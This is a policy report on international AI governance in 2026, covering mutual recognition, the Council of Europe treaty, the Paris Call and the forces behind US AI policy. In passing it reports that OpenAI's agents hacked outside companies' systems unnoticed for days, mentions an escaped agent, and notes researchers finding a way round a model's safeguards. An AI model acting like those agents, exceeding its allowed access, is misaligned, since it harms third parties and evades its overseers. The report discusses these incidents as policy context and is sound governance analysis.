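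Countries have gone much further in accepting each other's approvals in aviation. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a country must accept another's airworthiness certificates if they meet minimum international standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets the standards and audits national authorities. The EU and the United States also have an agreement, in force since 2011, that lets their regulators rely on much of each other's work when approving aircraft.

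Countries can also withdraw their trust in another country's oversight. In January 2014 the American aviation regulator decided that India's safety oversight fell short of international standards. Indian airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones until India regained its rating in April 2015. The threat of losing business gave India a strong reason to hire inspectors.

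The Boeing 737 MAX showed the danger of relying too heavily on safety checks done by others. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after American officials had left much of the safety work to Boeing. Recognition of American approvals still allowed European regulators to carry out their own review, and they let the aircraft return two months after the Americans did.

Aviation succeeded because governments first agreed on minimum standards, crashes are hard to hide, and investigators publish the causes. AI has few of these advantages. Governments haven't agreed on a test for loss of control, and OpenAI took days to notice what its agents had done. A first agreement on AI would be more likely to succeed if it covered something laboratories can measure and repeat, such as whether a model helps with a defined set of hacking tasks.

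### Could California accept a European safety framework?

A few AI laws already contain equivalence clauses, under which complying with one rule counts as complying with another. None would let a developer automatically satisfy an American law with its European safety framework.

| Law | What it can accept | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 39 | Assessments of high-risk systems by bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU | Covers the assessors, not foreign rules; no such agreement exists for AI |
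| California S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports made under equivalent federal rules | No binding federal rules exist yet, and EU reports don't count |
| Texas's AI law | NIST's framework, or another recognised one, as part of a legal defence | Helps only a company that finds its own violation through an internal review |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Impact assessments written for a similar law | The state replaced the Act in 2026 |

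India has no clause because it has no equivalent duties to waive. Its planned AI law could include one from the start.

Suppose a developer in San Francisco has written a full safety framework for the EU's Code of Practice and wants California to accept it. The framework covers most of what California's S.B. 53 requires, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards, security and the people responsible. S.B. 53 also requires the framework to describe how the company incorporates international standards, so the company can cite the EU code there. But S.B. 53 is stricter in two ways. The company must publish the framework itself, whereas a summary can satisfy the EU code, and the framework must address catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models.

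California would also need to amend its law. The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties, but a state can decide for itself which documents to accept. Legislators could model the amendment on the clause on incident reports. A developer could then declare that it follows the EU code, publish the framework with permitted redactions, and add a page on internal use. The attorney general would need to keep the power to sue if the company broke its promises. Otherwise only EU officials could act on a violation in San Francisco, and they can't enter the company's offices there.

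Perhaps few companies would use such a clause. California fines developers for breaking their own promises, so a cautious lawyer would advise a company to keep a separate, vaguer framework for the state. Recognition would become attractive only if California first set a minimum standard that a vague framework couldn't meet.

A federal regulator like the one proposed in Congress would have more to offer in negotiations. It could accept the European framework if the AI Office accepted evaluations by auditors licensed in the United States, which would save companies time as well as paperwork. If the AI Office, Illinois and the federal regulator each required a separate six-week evaluation, one after another, a company would spend 18 weeks on them. If all three accepted one evaluation and two of them each added their own two-week test, it would spend ten weeks. The extra tests would also reduce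 the risk that all three relied on the same mistake.

The two regulators would need a confidentiality agreement, access to each other's methods, and a right to suspend recognition. The American regulator would have to trust the EU's AI Office, which is short of specialists, and the AI Office would have to trust auditors whom developers pay. CAISI's instructions to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation don't rule out such a deal, since it would reduce the burden on American companies. But the administration rejects global governance and may dislike accepting a document with a European name.

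### The Council of Europe's treaty

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. Countries that join must keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, assess risks, and give people a way to challenge serious harm. Each country decides how to meet these requirements, so the treaty would not by itself give companies one set of rules.

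The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. India has not signed. By late October 2026 only the EU had ratified, on 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members, according to the legal journal eucrim. The EU isn't a member, so at least four more parties must ratify, including at least three members. The United States signed under President Biden, but ratification would normally require the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

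The treaty has wide exemptions. It excludes national security activities, although governments must still respect human rights law when they carry them out, as the European Commission (2025) explained in its proposal to ratify. It also excludes national defence, as well as research on AI that isn't yet available for use unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. The American order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models would therefore probably fall outside the treaty, and so might much of developers' work on unreleased models.

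Each government can also choose whether to apply the treaty's duties to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU declared that it would apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act, so ratification gave companies hardly any new work. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticised the unclear rules on the private sector, which develops most AI. The flexibility made it easier for the United States to sign, but it also means a government could ratify the treaty and change very little.

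Some European politicians want a much stricter treaty. In the European Parliament's debate of October 2026, Soares reported, Lagodinsky proposed turning the Hiroshima process into binding rules that include the United States and China, like an arms control agreement. Voss wanted inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory tests before release. AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear programmes, where inspectors can count uranium and visit a few large plants. Inspectors could visit large data centres, but they would also need to know what the chips were doing, and nobody could inspect every copy of an open-weight model.

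### The proposals of 2026

After the hacking incidents of the summer, governments made several new proposals for cooperation on frontier models. The United Nations already had two bodies to build on: a scientific panel of 40 experts, which reviews the evidence on AI in an annual report, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every country can take part. Neither can make rules. Even shared evidence has become politically contentious. In February 2026, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members.

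| Proposal | Support from the US, EU and India | Main content | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish and Norwegian call, 21 September | European Commission; not the US or India at launch | Mandatory testing, shared incident reports and a possible international institution | Powers, budget and timetable |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Several EU countries; not the US or India | Common evaluations, shutdown mechanisms and alerts | Shared risk limits, deadlines and penalties |
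| Secretary-General's call, 23 November | Addressed to all UN members | A global framework within a year, with independent oversight | An agreed text |

#### The Finnish and Norwegian call

The leaders of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, signed the call at its launch, as did the Commission's president. By the next day 21 countries had joined, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, India, France and the United Kingdom were not on the launch list.

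*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the President of the Republic of Finland (2026), asks UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Such a body would monitor the technology and give governments a place to respond together. It couldn't order a developer to stop unless states gave it that power. It would also depend on information from developers in countries that haven't endorsed the idea.

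#### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, to discuss the Paris Call. The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out one company, Japan's Sakana AI. The declaration remains open to other signatories.

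US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States didn't sign the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that China, Google and Meta didn't sign either. India isn't listed among the governments that signed or those that didn't.

The most useful promise is that developers will have ways to shut down unreleased models during training and internal use, which most existing laws barely cover. Signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and put them in a shared repository. If they do, a regulator in Nairobi could compare two models without testing either. But developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", a phrase each company can interpret for itself. Josh Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration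 on AI safety and security*, noted that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

#### The Secretary-General's call

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. He wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) described a modest starting point of agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

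The next day Guterres told the Security Council that companies should be accountable for AI as they are in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Those industries took decades to build their international systems, and a single transatlantic agreement on medicine inspections took 21 years. A year might be enough to agree on incident categories or a few common tests. Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

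Participants at the Barbados summit also asked for shared regional pools of AI chips, so that poorer countries could use and test the technology themselves. Europeans and Americans often neglect this demand. A government without chips and trained staff can join a testing agreement, but it has to trust the other members' results. China is appealing to the same governments by offering similar help through its proposed cooperation organisation.

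### Should governments accept fragmentation?

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that waiting for global governance is a waste of time. It sees the important work moving from summits to the organisations that use AI, such as banks that decide on credit, laboratories that develop diagnostic tests and city governments that choose investments. It argues that these organisations need rules that fit their work, and that companies that learn to operate under different regimes will shape the technology. The Russian researcher Anton Tamarovich also calls fragmentation a "new normal" and recommends that smaller coalitions align technical standards and share experience.

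*Fragmentation and the Future*, a study in the journal Global Policy, supports part of this argument. Drawing on the history of environmental, trade and security agreements, it finds that a central institution can be more efficient and politically powerful, but may also be slow and brittle, and may have to choose between strict rules and broad membership. Its strongest warning is that locking in a badly designed institution could be worse than fragmentation.

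The argument works well for the Council on Foreign Relations' own examples, such as credit decisions, where most of the harm from a bad rule stays in one country. Crosswalks, certificates and shared terms for incidents would remove much duplicated work without forcing any government to change its law.

Interoperability works much less well for frontier models. Tamarovich reports that Guterres warned in New Delhi that without a common baseline, fragmentation would "increase costs, weaken safety, and deepen divisions". Interoperability can reduce the costs, but it can't provide protection that no law requires. It lets regulators use one another's evidence, but if the country where a developer works doesn't require tests of internal models, there is no evidence to share. All three governments could then miss the same escaped agent, even if they fully recognised one another's rules.

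Governments could set a minimum standard for these models without a single global law if each required the same few things: tests before internal use as well as before release, prompt reports of serious incidents to a body that can combine them, and access for qualified evaluators. Each could add stricter duties and keep its own rules for hiring tools and chatbots. Because only a few countries host leading developers, such a standard would need the support of far fewer governments than a treaty on all AI. But it would need the United States, where most of those developers are based, and China, whose companies publish many of the most capable open-weight models. Neither country has endorsed the Finnish and Norwegian call or the Paris Call.

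## What persuades American officials, companies and voters to act on AI safety?

In 2026, American officials acted on AI safety mostly after an incident or after a new model alarmed them. Warnings alone had less visible effect, even from the heads of AI companies. The November elections softened President Trump's language but had not produced a federal law by early December. Large majorities of voters want the government to keep AI under human control, but their clearest votes so far have been against data centres.

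### What each group can deliver

| Group | What it can do | What it can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Order agencies to test models, restrict exports and extract promises from companies | Create lasting duties for companies |
| Security agencies | Test models for dangerous abilities such as hacking | Set rules for how developers manage other risks |
| CAISI | Test five developers' models before release and compare methods with allies | Delay or block a release |
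| Congress | Pass binding national rules and fund a regulator | Override a veto without two-thirds of both houses |
| State governments | Pass binding laws and sue developers | Sign treaties |
| AI companies | Postpone a model or change a test immediately | Bind their competitors |
| Voters | Replace politicians and, in some places, block a data centre | Decide the details of a federal rule |

To get a dangerous model held back within days, advocates have to persuade its developer or the Commerce Department. Getting independent audits every year requires persuading Congress or a state legislature.

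Democrats and Republicans in Congress have different reasons to act. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos led her to support that bill's predecessor, according to Bullock. Celeste Maloy, the Utah Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, cares about state powers, so a proposal that overrode state laws would probably lose her support, however good its safety rules were.

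### From Mythos to "robust regulation"

According to Bullock, before April 2026 the administration dismissed concerns about AI and national security and dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state laws. After Anthropic announced Mythos and limited its release, senior officials began to talk about balancing innovation and safety, and even considered requiring new models to be approved, as medicines are.

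| Date in 2026 | What the administration did | What had just happened | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Set up voluntary testing of new models | Mythos had alarmed officials | Event |
| 12 June | Cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models | Amazon's researchers had reported a way round one model's safeguards | A company's report |
| 30 June | Lifted the controls | Anthropic had built a new filter and promised officials earlier access | A company's concessions |
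| 12–14 September | Trump rejected new safety rules three days in a row | Heads of AI companies had called for regulation and a slowdown | Argument |
| 29 September | Trump and AI executives signed a voluntary accord | Developers had disclosed a series of safety failures | Events and public worry |
| 8 November | Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" | Republicans had lost both houses of Congress | Election |
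| 19 November | Trump rejected "robust regulation" | No obvious trigger; he was addressing foreign leaders | Unclear |

The arguments made in September had the least success. On 14 September Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He was answering some of the industry's most prominent leaders, who might have been expected to influence him more than activists or academics.

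Two weeks later Trump signed the accord with many of the same people. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

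In the election that followed, Republicans lost more than 40 House seats and at least seven in the Senate, according to CBS News' *10 takeaways from Trump's 60 Minutes interview* (2026). In that interview, broadcast five days after the vote, Trump was open to working with Democrats on safeguards, provided they didn't leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) noted that how far he would go was unclear. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The two statements are compatible if the safeguards he meant are promises like those in the September accord.

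The order of events doesn't prove that one caused the next. Advisers may have spent months privately making a case that Trump accepted only when an incident gave him a reason to act. The report from Amazon's researchers was also an argument, but it included a working example that officials could check. The government acted even though Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was.

Officials who act in a hurry after an incident use whatever powers they already have, which in June meant export controls. Bullock thinks the federal powers he wants from Congress might be worth having even if the current Commerce Department used them badly at first. With those powers, officials could respond to a later incident with an inspection or an order under published rules. People trying to persuade Washington therefore need a draft law and a technical explanation ready before the next incident, because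 officials may then have only days to choose a response.

### What voters want

The most useful recent poll is by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September (margin of error 2.9 percentage points). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. The share who chose "too fast" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. People under 30 were more worried than people over 60.

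The poll also asked how important various goals should be for the government. The table draws on *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

| Goal | Adults who call it "extremely" or "very" important | Party difference |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control | About 8 in 10 | Small |
| Protecting workers | About 8 in 10 | Small |
| Minimising environmental harm | Most | More important to Democrats |
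| Growing the economy | Most | More important to Republicans |
| Promoting innovation | About half | Small |
| Competing with countries such as China | Slightly fewer than for innovation | More important to Republicans |

Competition with China is Trump's main argument against regulation, but it comes last in this list. Neither party has gained much from public worry about AI. Only 31% of respondents approved of how Trump was handling AI, but when asked which party would do better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

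People could call every goal important without choosing between them, which limits what these answers show. In spring 2025 Gallup asked more than 3,000 adults to choose between safety rules and faster development. About 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred the fastest possible development. Support for keeping the rules was high in both parties. But Gallup didn't ask about any particular rule, so neither poll shows that voters want licences or compulsory audits.

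In an NBC exit poll in November, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, note that more people named other factors, including corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. They consider it unclear how much AI affected the results for Congress. The poll question also combined AI with data centres, so someone angry about an electricity bill and someone afraid of losing control over AI could have given the same answer.

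The local votes are easier to interpret. Voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centres, and 40 went against the industry. Politicians had noticed voters' anger before the election. In late September, the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly have passed before November concerned electricity costs, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it relatively toothless. Public anger can therefore lead to a law on power prices without changing how frontier models are tested.

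#### Does talking about catastrophe help?

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from harms such as discrimination and job losses, as some campaigners worry. In three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, they showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, and then asked about their concerns. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Throughout, participants worried much more about the immediate harms.

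A campaign can therefore talk about both, and the AP-NORC results suggest starting with human control and jobs, which matter to Democrats and Republicans. The experiments measured concern shortly after people read a headline, and didn't test whether anyone would change their vote or call a senator. They also took place before AI agents had broken into other companies' computers, so warnings may sound less speculative now.

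### What the election money achieved

AI groups tried to influence Congress more directly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that they spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, based on a count by the writer Molly White. Gage uses a different tracker and gives a lower total of $72.3 million, in which groups that want more safeguards spent $44.4 million and industry groups that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million.

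Some of the money on the safety side also came from the industry. The larger safety network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic, and Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that it doesn't use the money for elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The main opposing network, Leading the Future, wants a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million.

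The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, a law the network disliked. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain a supporter of its position. Legislators in other states may still have learned from the race that writing an AI law can attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

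After that, both networks became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the largest bet on a competitive race was $4.8 million, which two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate. Her opponent won after calling her "Data Center Darline". Public First's Republican arm spent more than $857,000 on Scott Singer, who failed to unseat a House Democrat in Florida whom Leading the Future supported.

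Claims of success need the same scepticism. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs raised their success rate by giving small amounts to candidates who were certain to win. Two smaller groups critical of the AI industry, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, opposed 11 candidates, all of whom lost. In a year with such large Republican losses, a record like that depends heavily on which races a group chooses.

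Leading the Future began with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. The main federal proposals published since the election would all leave stronger state laws in place, which is the opposite of what the group wanted. The election result explains much of that, but the group's money evidently didn't prevent it. In October, even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

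### Companies that propose their own limits

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested tracking progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

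To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model some text and record the probability it assigned to each word that came next. If the probabilities for three words are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. A limit could, for example, forbid companies to go below a certain perplexity until an auditor had approved their safeguards.

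Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which included Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word, misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He added that limiting it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This training can make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting the next word, so a limit on perplexity might not restrict the more dangerous ability.

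It is encouraging that two leading competitors publicly discussed how to slow down and that one of them published numbers, but the companies would still choose the measure, the limits and what evidence is adequate. Brockman helped fund a campaign against strict regulation in the same year, and Anthropic has circulated a bill that critics consider too weak. Anthropic also has to satisfy investors. According to Basu, its leaked prospectus for a stock market listing set out a path to a value above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

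Legislators need the companies' knowledge, since no one else has tested the newest models as thoroughly, but they can use it without letting the companies decide the result. If Congress gave CAISI the power to limit capability growth, as the SAFE AI Act would, the companies could suggest measures and CAISI could reject the ones that are easy to manipulate. A government rule would also bind developers that refuse to join a voluntary agreement and reduce the risk that a pact between competitors breaks antitrust law.

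### Six ways to persuade Washington

#### National security

National security has so far been the most effective argument with the current administration. The administration's two strongest measures on frontier models, the testing order and the export controls, came from fear of hacking. Security officials can check a claim that a model finds flaws in banking software, and they have the authority to respond.

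The national security argument works less well for harms such as discrimination. It also encourages secrecy. In June, for example, the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. The argument is especially risky for foreign governments, because a European or Indian official who describes an American model as a potential weapon gives Washington a reason to keep it from foreigners, as Washington did with its June order.

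#### Competitiveness and public trust

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the White House in September that "safety is how trust is earned". The votes on data centres lend this argument some support, because companies can't grow without permission to build. Trump wants data centres to become "very popular" and suggested that continued opposition would force them overseas.

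But companies can also win popularity in ways that don't make models safer. Rugaber and colleagues reported that Trump said the executives had agreed to give more money to schools near data centres or to take steps to reduce energy costs. Competitiveness can also be an argument for developing AI faster. On 14 September Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and someone who believes that will see an extra month of testing as time lost to China.

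#### Working through the states

States can act while Washington is divided, as they did with their frontier laws and as California did again when it sued OpenAI.

*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes an industry campaign to block state AI rules and punish the legislators behind them. Illinois passed its law despite the campaign's spending, but a future Congress could still override all state AI laws. States also lack the classified information needed to judge AI's most dangerous abilities, so their laws are more useful as templates than as a replacement for federal rules.

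#### Technical cooperation with CAISI

The American and British institutes showed in 2024 that testers who work together can agree on facts even when their governments disagree about regulation. In September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump said afterwards that he hadn't wanted to do much with China "because we're leading", but he accepted this narrow arrangement, which didn't limit anyone's research. Having agreed to such a channel with its main rival, the administration would find it hard to explain why allies can't have one.

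CAISI can inform decisions but not make them. It belongs to the Commerce Department. By July, the department's secretary, Howard Lutnick, had not publicly expressed more worry about AI, although some other cabinet members had, according to Bullock. A foreign agency could spend a year building a good relationship with CAISI's scientists and see no change in American policy.

#### Companies that already comply abroad

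A developer that already writes a safety framework for the EU has less to lose from an American law that requires one. It may benefit, because its competitors would have the same costs. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed both the EU's Code of Practice and the Paris Call on AI safety, so their staff can tell Congress from experience what compliance involves. Republicans who distrust EU regulators may believe an American engineer who says a safety report took three weeks to write and didn't delay the product.

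But these companies will mostly recommend duties they can already meet. They may also support rules in one place and oppose them in another. OpenAI signed the EU code in August 2025, the same month Leading the Future launched with OpenAI's president as a major donor. Legislators should ask such companies for their compliance records and costs as well as their opinions.

#### Foreign pressure through market access

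The EU can change what American companies do by making safety a condition of selling in Europe. It has had much less success with American officials, and open pressure probably hardens their resistance. The US government responded to the EU's fines on X and Google with a travel ban on a former European commissioner and a threat of tariffs. The fines enforced laws on online platforms, so they are an imperfect guide to how American officials would react to pressure on AI safety, but those officials often treat all European digital rules as a single attack on American companies.

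That hostility is older than most of the enforcement, and it didn't stop the White House from setting up its own tests of frontier models while the EU was preparing to enforce the AI Act. Pressure may also deepen distrust, which Scott (2026) says in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech* already keeps officials on both sides from admitting how much they agree on. Restricting market access therefore works best as part of ordinary enforcement against a particular company. Threatening to restrict it unless Congress copies European law would probably give opponents of regulation their strongest talking point.

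### What European and Indian officials can do

American law forbids foreign governments to spend money on US elections, and European officials would be unlikely to persuade American voters anyway. Officials from Europe and India can do more as regulators, testers and customers.

| What they can do | Who has started |
|---|---|
| Exchange test methods and results with CAISI | The AI Office and the British institute, through the international testing network |
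| Investigate incidents that affect several countries | The AI Office, which has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Negotiate reliable access to American models | S. Krishnan of India's IT ministry, in Washington in June; the European Commission |
| Bring American officials into talks on frontier AI | France, which included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in its November discussions |
| Meet away from public disputes | The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, which held a private workshop on digital sovereignty in June |

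European officials could begin with an agreement on confidential incident reports, which the AI Act already allows. They could present it in Washington as a way to learn quickly about attacks on American companies. The agreement would fit CAISI's work on cybersecurity and require no change to American law. The June draft of the Great American AI Act contained a clause directing two federal agencies to form coalitions with allied governments on AI research and technical standards. European diplomats could ask the new committee chairs to include a similar clause in next year's bills.

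The AI Office could be especially useful to congressional staff who are designing a regulator. Its staff know how long it takes to hire specialists, which questions companies answer badly and what happens when a law starts before its technical standards are ready. Americans may trust an official who describes those problems more than one who recommends the AI Act as a model. The EU can have the same conversations in California, where it opened an office in 2022 and where the attorney general is investigating some of the same conduct by OpenAI.

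India's advantages are that it is one of the largest markets for American AI companies and that the Trump administration doesn't regard it as a hostile regulator. It could act on IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw's call for shared evaluation principles by testing whether safeguards that work in English also work in Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, and sending the results to CAISI and the developers. These tests could find flaws in American products that American testers are unlikely to find themselves.

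Indian customers can also use their contracts to ask for evidence of safety. Stockbrokers are already liable to investors for the AI outputs they rely on, so they have reason to demand test results and prompt incident reports from American suppliers. If India's banks and hospitals asked for the same documents that the AI Office asks for, developers would have a commercial reason to produce them everywhere. In Krishnan's talks about access, India could offer to protect the most capable models from theft and to report any misuse it finds, in return for reliable access.
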